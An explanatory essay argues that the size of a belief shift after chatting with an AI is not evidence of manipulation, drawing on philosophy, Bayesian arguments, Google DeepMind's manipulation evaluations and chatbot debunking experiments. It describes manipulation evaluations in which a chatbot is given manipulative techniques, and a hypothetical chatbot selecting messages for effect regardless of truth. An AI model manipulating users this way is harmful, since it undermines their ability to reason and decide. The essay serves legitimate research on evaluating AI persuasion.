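# Why persuasive effect size is not evidence of manipulation by AI

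## What a persuasion effect measures and what counts as manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, feels or does by communicating with them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now good enough at conversation to argue a case. Researchers ask people to rate their beliefs before and after discussing a political issue or a conspiracy theory with a chatbot, and the ratings often change noticeably. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Felix Simon, 2026) describes a large British experiment in which people's attitudes moved about 10 points further, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those of a comparison group.

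Results like that one invite an argument which runs roughly as follows:

1. After talking with the model, people changed their beliefs a great deal.
2. A model that changes people's beliefs a great deal does so by manipulating them.
3. Therefore the model manipulated them.

An experiment can supply the first premise. Hardly anyone states the second outright, but the conclusion does not follow without it. In a weaker version of the argument, a large change only makes manipulation more likely. That version depends on the premise that manipulation produces large changes more often than honest argument does.

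It is easy to find published writing that treats persuasiveness as manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) covers a new version of the rules Google DeepMind uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. It describes a new category "for persuasiveness", meant for models so effective that they can change users' beliefs, which Google calls "harmful manipulation". The current wording of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires more than persuasiveness. A model reaches the level if it has manipulative capabilities sufficient to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if severe harm can reasonably be expected. Still, the substantial change is what an experimenter can most easily measure.

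Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) turns the definition into a test. Of 610 people recruited online, some talked with a chatbot and others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The difference between the groups in changed beliefs and behaviour became the model's "manipulative efficacy". The chatbot was told to persuade and given a set of optional manipulative techniques, so a participant who changed their mind because of a factual argument would raise the score as much as one who gave in to a guilt trip. Google DeepMind counts manipulative cues in the transcripts separately, but relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the threshold. That choice is defensible for a company worried about large-scale misuse, since a propagandist may not care how minds get changed, but it makes "manipulative" an odd name for what is measured.

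According to Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, persuasion changes minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation skips that process and deceives them. Simon adds that people often conflate the two.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the experiments share a basic design. A participant reads a statement, say "My town should build a tram line", and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a group. One group talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement. The control group might instead chat about an unrelated subject, read a text or wait. Everyone then rates the statement again. Some researchers also measure behaviour. Google DeepMind (2026) follows the second rating with a behavioural test, which in the Gemini 3 Pro study was a chance to donate to a relevant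 cause or sign a petition.

The control group is there because ratings drift without any help from a persuader. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, and the mere fact of a question can set someone thinking. Chance alone decided who went into which group, so this drift should be about the same in both. Subtracting the control group's average change from the chatbot group's average change removes it:

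effect = (chatbot group after − before) − (control group after − before)

How to interpret a persuasion effect depends heavily on what the control group did. If its members did nothing, the effect includes everything participants learned from hearing the arguments. If the control group read flashcards, as in the Gemini 3 Pro study, the effect is only what the chatbot added to a written list of arguments. The same conversations could show a large effect in the first comparison and a small one in the second.

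### Three ways to state one effect

Suppose that 200 people rate the tram statement, 100 in each group, with these (invented) results:

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | People above 50 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 42 | 56 | +14 | 60 of 100 |
| Control | 42 | 44 | +2 | 40 of 100 |

The effect is 14 − 2 = 12 scale points. This is the easiest figure to picture, but it is hard to compare with one from a study that used a scale from 1 to 7.

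To standardise a persuasion effect, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the participants' ratings spread around their average. If the effect is 12 points and the standard deviation is 24, the standardised difference is 12 / 24 = 0.5. The result therefore depends on who took part. Among people who mostly agreed with one another to begin with, the standard deviation might be 12, and the same 12-point shift would give a standardised difference of 1.0.

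The third measure, the odds ratio, needs a yes-or-no outcome, so we count participants as supporters if they end up above the midpoint of 50. The odds of being a supporter are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the chatbot group and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, in the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. It would be true to say that the chatbot more than doubled the odds of supporting the tram, but the chatbot group has only 50% more supporters than the control group (60 against 40), and the average participant moved by 12 points. Google DeepMind reports manipulative efficacy as an odds ratio.

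Percentages also cause confusion, because a "20% reduction" in a belief usually means 20% of its starting level. Someone who falls from 80 to 64 on the scale has dropped 16 points, which is 20% of 80. A 20-point drop would take them to 60, a reduction of 25%. In the field's best-known study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI argue people out of conspiracy theories. The abstract attached to their data gives the reduction as about 20%, but The Decoder, a technology news site, misreported it as "about 20 percentage points".

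### What the number establishes

If the groups were alike at the start and had similar dropout rates, an effect of 12 points is good evidence that the conversation caused the change. A survey of people who happen to use chatbots could not provide evidence this strong. Participants may still report beliefs they do not hold, because they guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot arguing for trams can guess more easily than someone in the control group.

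The size of a persuasion effect does not show which feature of the conversation caused it. A chatbot's side of a discussion contains facts, some of them perhaps false, but it also has a tone, a length, omissions and maybe some flattery. The experimenters randomly assigned people to all of this together or to none of it. Similarly, a trial of a cough syrup with four ingredients can show that the syrup works but not which ingredient is responsible. To find that out, someone has to vary the ingredients one at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out to do something like this in its political experiments. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* lists the questions behind those experiments, including whether persuasion depends mainly on the size of the model and whether tailoring the message to the individual matters.

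Researchers can also look for signs of manipulation in the transcripts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) compares four automated methods of scoring manipulation or persuasive quality with how far participants' beliefs moved. A 1-to-5 rating of overall persuasiveness matched belief change most closely, and the paper concludes that predicting belief change is a fundamentally different task from detecting manipulation in text. The comparison does not show that the detectors are bad at detecting manipulation, but it does mean that researchers cannot substitute either measurement for the other.

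### Working definitions

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This definition is broader than Simon's and more useful here, because it lets an experimenter say that a chatbot persuaded people without knowing how it did so.

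Rational persuasion is persuasion by means of relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which people can examine and reject. Manipulation undermines or bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means instilling a false belief, is one kind. A guilt trip is another, and it need not contain any false statements. Coercion is not persuasion, because it relies on threats or on incentives that the person cannot reasonably refuse, and it can succeed without changing the person's opinion.

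El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions of rationally persuasive and manipulative AI outputs begin with the same clause, which requires that the output be likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. The definitions differ only in their later clauses, which concern the means. An experiment that finds a large belief shift shows that the shared clause holds, but it does not test the clauses that distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion.

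Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. All three describe how an influence works. European regulators also consider the method. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices class a system's influence as lawful persuasion if the system presents arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions while explaining its objectives and functioning. Effects also matter legally, because the prohibition applies only if the manipulative method materially distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

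Honest persuasion can have a much larger effect than deception. Suppose a patient is sure that a chest pain is indigestion and rates the need for heart surgery at 5 out of 100. The doctor shows the patient the blocked artery on a scan, accurately describes the risks of operating and of waiting, and answers every question. The patient then rates the need at 95. Meanwhile, a furniture salesman tells each customer that a sofa is the last one at this price, though there are forty more in the warehouse. Most customers have heard that line before, and their average interest in the sofa rises only from 40 to 42. The doctor produced a 90-point shift by rational persuasion and the salesman a 2-point shift by deception, so ranking them by effect size would wrongly single out the doctor as the more manipulative.

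Manipulation can even occur without any change in belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an early study of informed consent in medicine. A physician makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient does not take a drug. The patient, intimidated and hoping for a better relationship with the doctor, agrees without being convinced that it is the best course. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation, yet the patient's belief in the drug, rated before and after, might not change.

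A harmful outcome, like a large persuasive effect, does not show that an AI used manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harms, which come from what the person ends up believing or doing, from process harms, which are the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves. Honest argument can lead to outcome harms. For example, an AI might use good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend work on process harms, partly because companies had neglected them. Google DeepMind based its framework for assessing manipulation risk on their paper, but the framework concentrates on outcomes.

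Ordinary people's sense of the word "manipulation" does not settle what counts as manipulation either. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 people in the UK to rate 42 influence techniques on how covert each one was, how much choice it left, how effective it seemed and how much harm it could do. Participants saw the manipulative and coercive techniques as harmful but overt, and the persuasive ones as harmless but covert, though some techniques fitted both groups. The researchers had expected manipulative techniques to be rated as covert, in line with the many scholars who regard covertness as the mark of manipulation.

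Real conversations also usually mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction between the two is hard to maintain in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. If the client then signs up for three more sessions a week, nobody can tell from the sign-up alone whether the evidence or the shaming persuaded them.

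## Theory: why the size of a belief change does not identify its cause

Philosophers have proposed at least half a dozen accounts of manipulation, and they disagree even about everyday cases. To see how these accounts relate to belief change, we can hold the change fixed. Suppose a pension adviser phones a client about a new fund. Before the call, the client thinks the fund has a 40% chance of beating a savings account over ten years. Afterwards, the client says 70%. Did the adviser manipulate the client?

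### What each account needs to know

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) says that if there is a dominant view of manipulation, it is that manipulation occurs only when someone intentionally bypasses or subverts another person's rational capacities. To apply this view to the phone call, we need to know how the adviser's words influenced the client. If the client weighed up the fund's record and charges, nothing bypassed their reason.

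It is hard to say what counts as "bypassing" reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the word, taken literally, fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, but not nagging or guilt trips, because the target of a guilt trip still deliberates. If "bypassing reason" means any non-rational influence, it covers far too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. But this definition concerns how much thinking the adviser invited, and a client who thinks hard about a pitch may change their belief by 1 point or by 60.

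*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. It compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from the settings the manipulator considers ideal. An adviser who talks up a fund they privately think is poor is therefore acting manipulatively, but an adviser who sincerely and wrongly thinks the fund is excellent is not.

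On this view, no technique is manipulative in itself. A speaker who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves is engaged in moral persuasion. The same description would be manipulative if the speaker thought it irrelevant to the listener's decision and used it as a distraction. Noggle also lists what we would have to find out in a case where Smith makes Jones angry: how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. These are all facts about what Smith thinks and expects, and the list does not include how much angrier Jones actually became.

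Trickery does not cover everything people call manipulation. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* objects that the trickery account leaves out pressure tactics, among other cases. Other philosophers treat non-coercive pressure as manipulative in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who hold that influence becomes manipulative when its main aim shifts from convincing the person in good faith to engineering agreement by pressing on weak points in their motivation. For the pension client, we would ask whether the adviser made it awkward or hard to say no. The amount of pressure matters, since enough of it turns manipulation into coercion, but pressure is not belief change. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to unite pressure and trickery by arguing that both work through mistakes. Pressure works when the target gives in against their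 own better judgement, so a client who signs under it has been manipulated even though their judgement of the fund has not changed.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum see hiddenness as the defining feature of manipulation. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. Sunstein opens the chapter on definitions in *Manipulation* with a Facebook experiment that users would have found hard to notice. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative ones, to find out whether the emotions they displayed would change. On the hidden-influence view, the important question about the pension call is whether the client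 knew, or could easily have found out, how the adviser was influencing them.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. In an example Klenk borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She can see what he is doing, but she cancels the trip out of guilt. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without regard to whether it will show the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk later renamed carelessness "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the old word suggested laziness rather than scheming.

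Suppose a developer builds a chatbot that tries out messages and keeps whichever ones move people's ratings furthest. If facts work best, the chatbot will produce facts, but it will have selected them for their effect and would have dropped them if flattery had worked better. On Klenk's view, this seems to count as manipulation however good the facts are, and even if none of the messages worked. Other philosophers would hesitate to call it manipulation, because a program may not have the kind of intentions their accounts require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them say that technology can manipulate only in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like".

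Barnhill's own definition comes closest to counting consequences. It resembles Noggle's, but adds that the person must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically, or in the present context probably, not in their self-interest. We would therefore need to know whether the adviser's influence was likely to leave the client worse off, which is a different question from how much the client's beliefs changed. Someone already close to agreeing to a ruinous investment needs only a small push, while a huge change of mind about the age of the universe will probably do no harm. Barnhill's condition also fits poorly with manipulation for a person's own good. If a friend uses an underhand tactic to stop someone going back to an abusive partner, most people would still call it manipulation.

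A few philosophers have abandoned strict definitions of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, including exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target. No single feature is essential, but the more of them an influence has, the more clearly it is manipulation. Of these three, only unwanted effects are an outcome, and the size of an effect doesn't determine whether it is unwanted.

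Under each of these accounts, an adviser who shifts the client's rating by 30 points may or may not have manipulated the client, depending on facts that the two ratings do not include.

### Attempts that fail

Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt, so a guilt trip that has no effect can still be manipulative. Similarly, a lie that nobody believes is still a lie, because lying means trying to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false.

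Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are stricter. In a passage that Klenk quotes, they write that manipulators have, strictly speaking, succeeded only when the target is unaware of their scheming. Klenk takes this to mean that the Trojan horse would not have been manipulation if the Trojans had seen through it, and objects that what a person did cannot depend on how the target reacts. Suppose a car salesperson plays on a buyer's pride by asking what their colleagues will think when they see the car, and the buyer recognises the trick. If manipulation has to stay hidden, the salesperson did not manipulate the buyer, only because the buyer was alert or lucky, even though the salesperson behaved exactly as they would have with a more gullible customer.

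Some of this disagreement goes away once we separate acting manipulatively from being manipulated, as Klenk suggests. The salesperson acted manipulatively, but the buyer was not manipulated. Similarly, in an experiment, a chatbot that changes nobody's mind may still have tried to make people feel guilty in every conversation. To show that people were manipulated, a researcher does need to find some effect on them, but it may be on their actions rather than their beliefs, and the manipulative part of the conversation must have caused it.

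In the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold that a manipulation attempt succeeds only if it changes the person's view, but that attempts can harm people whatever their impact, so they count manipulative cues separately. They call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", and explain in a footnote that they chose "persuasive" over "manipulative" because the conversations may include both kinds of cue.

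### When size would be evidence

A large shift can still be a symptom of manipulation. Fever is not part of the definition of malaria, but a doctor who finds a fever in a traveller has some reason to suspect malaria. The strength of that reason depends on how common fever is among travellers without malaria.

The same goes for belief shifts. Suppose we call any shift of 20 points or more large, and want to know whether a conversation that produced one was manipulative. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

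odds of manipulation after seeing the shift = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of a large shift if the persuader manipulates, divided by its probability if the persuader argues honestly. Suppose that 50% of manipulative conversations produce a large shift, and 45% of honest ones do. The ratio is 0.50 / 0.45, or about 1.11. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.)

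If 200 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, we should expect a large shift in 100 of those 200 and in 360 of the 800 honest ones. Manipulation then accounts for 100 of the 460 large shifts, or about 22%. The probability of manipulation was 20% before we knew the size of the shift, so learning that the shift was large raises it by less than two percentage points.

If only 10% of honest conversations produced a large shift, the ratio would be 5 and the probability of manipulation would rise from 20% to about 56%. If honest argument produced large shifts more often than manipulation did, a large shift would make manipulation less likely. We can't tell which of these situations we are in just from knowing that manipulation often works, because that gives us only the numerator of the ratio.

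I doubt anyone can work out the likelihood ratio by reasoning alone. It takes an experiment in which similar persuaders argue honestly and dishonestly with similar people. It is reasonable to argue that the ratio must be above 1, since a manipulator can use every true argument an honest persuader has and add false ones, and so with equal skill should do at least as well. But this compares the best messages each could write, whereas the ratio depends on the messages people actually receive. People may resort to tricks mostly when the facts are against them, which would concentrate manipulation in the cases that are hardest to win. Listeners also notice some tricks and trust the speaker less afterwards.

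### How much evidence a shift requires

Bayes' rule also gives a standard for how far an ideally rational listener should move. If a rating of 80 means a belief that the statement has an 80% chance of being true, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If the person drops to 64, the odds become 64 to 36, or about 1.78, which is a fall by a factor of 2.25. The drop is warranted if the conversation supplied evidence 2.25 times as probable if the statement is false as if it is true. Two modest, independent pieces of evidence, each 1.5 times as probable if the statement is false, would be enough.

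Someone who goes from 49% to 99% confidence in a statement needs far more evidence. Their odds rise from about 0.96 to 99, which takes evidence of about 103 to 1 in favour of the statement.

| Rating before | Rating after | Points moved | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 2.25 to 1 against |
| 99 | 83 | 16 | about 20 to 1 against |
| 94 | 99 | 5 | about 6 to 1 in favour |
| 49 | 99 | 50 | about 103 to 1 in favour |

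The number of points a belief moves is a poor guide to the evidence needed to move it, because even small changes near the ends of the scale take strong evidence. A 16-point drop from 99 takes evidence nine times as strong as a 16-point drop from 80, and a 5-point rise from 94 to 99 takes stronger evidence than a 16-point drop from 80 to 64.

The calculation assumes that ratings are probabilities, and often they are not. A rating of 70 for "My town should build a tram line" might express mild support, or strong support with one reservation, but it does not express a 70% chance that the statement is true. Even with factual statements, people round their answers, and some choose 50 to mean that they have no idea.

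A group's average change reveals even less about the cause than one person's change does. If everyone in a group falls from 80% to 64%, each person needs evidence that favors the opposite view by 2.25 to 1. But the average also falls from 80% to 64% if four people in five don't move at all and the fifth drops to 0%. No finite amount of evidence can take a probability from 80% to exactly zero. Even if the fifth person rounded down from 0.4%, they needed evidence of about 1,000 to 1.

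People can also have good reason to change their minds without receiving new evidence. A mathematician who reads a valid proof may go from doubt to near certainty, even though the theorem already followed from things they accepted. A chatbot might prompt a smaller change of this kind by pointing out that two of a person's beliefs contradict each other. The simple version of Bayes' rule leaves out such changes because it assumes that people have already drawn every conclusion that follows from their beliefs.

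### Shifts that look too large to be honest

This arithmetic supports the strongest version of the argument from size. Suppose a chatbot offers someone two weak pieces of evidence for a claim, each worth 1.5 to 1, and the person's confidence goes from 49 to 99. The evidence warranted a rise to only about 68. Something else must explain the other 31 points, plausibly pressure, flattery or an exaggerated account of the evidence. A defender could add that anyone is unlikely to have honest evidence worth 100 to 1 that fits into a ten-minute chat on a question that has divided well-informed people for decades, since such evidence would probably have settled the experts' disagreement. So it is sensible to look closely at what the chatbot said when someone leaves a short conversation about a disputed question almost certain of one side.

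A large shift in belief seems suspicious when the evidence looks too weak to justify it, and strong enough evidence removes that suspicion. If a medical test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people, a positive result is 99 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one. An honest doctor who reports that result should raise a patient's belief that they are ill from 49% to just under 99%. The heart patient who went from 5% to 95% after seeing the scan needed evidence with a ratio of 361 to 1, and a clear picture of a blocked artery may well be that strong. Someone who moves from 50% to 55% because of an invented statistic has moved 5 points more than the evidence justifies. A filter that flagged only large shifts would stop the doctor and let the invented statistic through.

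To make the comparison, a researcher has to work out how much the information should have changed the listener's belief, which is harder than subtracting one rating from another. The answer depends partly on how much reason the listener had to trust the speaker. The researcher also has to check whether the information was true. If the doctor had made up the positive test result, the patient would have reasoned well from false information, and the move from 49 to 99 would still match the apparent evidence perfectly.

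An excessive shift does not prove manipulation either, because some people overreact to honest information. A speaker may say that a study is small and preliminary, and the listener may still treat it as conclusive. On Noggle's account, that speaker has not manipulated the listener, because the speaker did not intend to lead the listener astray.

### A rational listener can still be steered

A shift in belief that is perfectly proportionate to the evidence may not rule out manipulation, just as an excessive shift does not prove it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without further information, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than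 guilty.

The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report the result honestly. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent.

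Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The investigation incriminates all 30, along with 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers, so the judge convicts all 60, half of whom are innocent. The prosecutor cannot get more convictions, because if the investigation incriminated one more innocent person, fewer than half of those incriminated would be guilty and the judge would acquit them all.

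The prosecutor tells no lies, and the judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The judge changes each belief exactly as much as the evidence warrants. For the 60 convicted defendants, the judge's belief in their guilt rises from 30% to 50%. For the other 40, all of whom are innocent, it falls from 30% to 0%. The prosecutor therefore gets every conviction from the smaller shift in belief, while the larger shift clears innocent people.

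The judge's average belief does not change. In sixty of every hundred cases the judge ends up 50% confident of guilt, and in the other forty, 0% confident, which averages to the 30% the judge started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that in their model a rational listener's average belief after persuasion always equals the belief beforehand, whatever the persuader chooses to reveal. A researcher who measured only the judge's average belief would report that the prosecutor had no effect, even though the conviction rate rose from zero to 60%.

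A persuasion experiment can have a non-zero average effect even when its listeners are rational. The judge's average change in belief is zero only across guilty and innocent defendants together. Among the guilty alone, the judge's belief in guilt rises by 20 points every time. An experiment about one true statement is like a trial of one guilty defendant, so honest evidence should raise people's belief in the statement on average.

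Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge depends on the account of manipulation. The prosecutor hides nothing and does not bypass the judge's reason, so this is not manipulation on accounts that require either. It is more likely to be manipulation on Klenk's account, because the prosecutor chose the investigation for the convictions it would bring and did not care how well it would reveal the reasons for convicting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader cannot distort or conceal a result, but real persuaders usually can. A salesperson, for example, can run ten tests and mention only the one that went well. Noggle counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation, and gives the example of a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for its managers.

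An honest prosecutor who ordered the same flawed test because the budget did not cover a better one would have changed the judge's beliefs in exactly the same way. To evaluate the original prosecutor, we would therefore need to know which other investigations were possible and why the prosecutor chose this one.

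## One-sided experiments: AI conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether a large belief shift points to manipulation, because many psychologists doubted that honest argument could move people who believe them. They thought these beliefs meet a need, such as the need for certainty or control, and that believers ignore evidence that threatens them. Anyone who holds this view should suspect manipulation when a chatbot changes believers' minds.

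Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had offered them the wrong facts. Two people who think the US government let the September 11 attacks happen may have different reasons, so the same leaflet can't answer both, but a language model can respond to whatever reasons each person gives. Their experiments are one-sided, meaning that the AI always argues in the same direction, in this case against the conspiracy theory.

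### How the conversations worked

In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues recruited Americans online, matching the sample to the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only the roughly 72% of participants who described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it 50 or higher.

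Sixty percent of these believers, chosen at random, discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The other 40% talked with the same model about American health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

For the conversations about conspiracy theories, the model received the participant's reasons and rating and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing the theory. The prompt also asked for simple language, arguments based on the person's own reasoning, and a conversation that let people reflect on their beliefs, but it did not tell the model to be accurate.

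The second experiment was nearly identical. The researchers blocked pasting, so participants could not easily have another chatbot write their answers, and reworded the opening question so it only indirectly called the theories conspiracies.

### What changed

According to the original article, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief in the treatment groups fell by about a fifth from its initial level. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

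The standardised difference in the first experiment was 1.15, which is very large for a short conversation, but the choice of participants inflates it. Everyone started in the upper half of the scale, so their ratings had a standard deviation of only about 15 points. The average participant's rating in the treatment group fell from about 84 to about 66, which means they still thought the theory was more likely true than false.

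People who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, about 6 points. The researchers surveyed participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound. Nearly a third of participants had dropped out by the two-month survey, but the dropout rate was almost the same in both groups.

The treatment group also lost some belief in theories that the AI had never mentioned. Ratings of other popular theories that participants had believed beforehand fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group. This is consistent with the idea that evidence changed people's minds, even though the AI gave no evidence about those theories. Someone who learns that a theory they found convincing has little support also learns that their judgement of such theories is unreliable, which is a good reason to be less sure of the others.

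Another possible explanation is that the conversations made people dismiss conspiracies in general, including real ones such as MKUltra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments on people in the 1950s and 1960s. The survey included three real conspiracies, and the gap between belief in the real and the false ones widened by 1.5 points more in the treatment group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). This is weak evidence that the conversations improved people's ability to tell real conspiracies from false ones.

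Deciding which theories are false also takes some judgement. The 2024 survey included the statement that special interest groups are suppressing, or have suppressed, technologies for cheaper or cleaner energy, and counted it as false. A later survey by several of the same researchers lists the same sentence among the true conspiracies.

In the second experiment, about 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, and the AI still had to argue against it. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but there were fewer than twenty of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. The pattern across all the theories is more informative. Belief fell by about 16 points for the most implausible theories, but by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant, for the theories that were the least implausible after the real conspiracies.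 We would expect this if the effect depends on how much evidence the AI can give against a theory, whereas flattery or pressure should work about equally well whether the theory is plausible or absurd.

### The correction and later experiments

In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems a journal is still examining. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the manuscript described them, and an error in the merging code added spliced rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported both problems to the journal and supplied a corrected analysis.

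Costello and colleagues deposited the corrected data in September 2026. After proper screening, the first experiment has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. Of these, 2,044 have complete ratings from before and after the conversation, compared with the 2,190 believers in the original abstract. The reduction in belief is still about 20%. As of early December 2026, *Science* did not appear to have published a correction. The more exact figures, such as 16.8 and 12.3 points, come from the original article, and the corrected ones may differ slightly.

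Other experiments also support the finding. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Dartmouth political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* (2026), a Dutch and German team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, had people debate a theory about COVID-19, and belief fell by 7.9 points relative to the control group. The team had expected health beliefs to be harder to shift, and noted that the most popular topic in the 2024 experiments was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which probably matters little to most people's lives today.

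Other experiments come from overlapping groups of researchers. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Belief fell by 13.1 points more among those who discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, than among those who talked with it about working from home. The conversations did not improve attitudes towards Jews in the sample as a whole, but among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group.

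Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the effect on belief remained a month later. Among people who had the debunking conversation, the average belief rating fell from 82 to 67, then rose only to 70. Much of the decay in the effect came from a drop in the control group's ratings over the same period.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested theories that were only days old. They ran one experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when investigators had released few facts.

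| Experiment | Theories discussed | Fall in belief beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Any that participants named | 16.8 points |
| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | Any that participants named | 12.3 points |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic | 13.1 points |
| Ballot and colleagues, AI labelled as AI | COVID-19 | 7.9 points |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, first experiment | Attempt on Trump's life | 7.0 points |
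| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, second experiment | Killing of Charlie Kirk | 7.5 points |

The effects are smallest for COVID-19 and for the newest theories, where the AI had the least evidence to draw on. But the experiments also differ in their models, participants and dates, so the ranking supports only tentative conclusions.

### What changed people's minds

For the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo had made in example conversations covering the eleven main types of theory. The checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. Finding no false claims in a random sample of that size would still be compatible with about 2% of the model's claims being false, and the uncertainty is somewhat greater here because the claims came from a small set of conversations. Even so, lies that rare seem unlikely to explain a 20% drop in belief.

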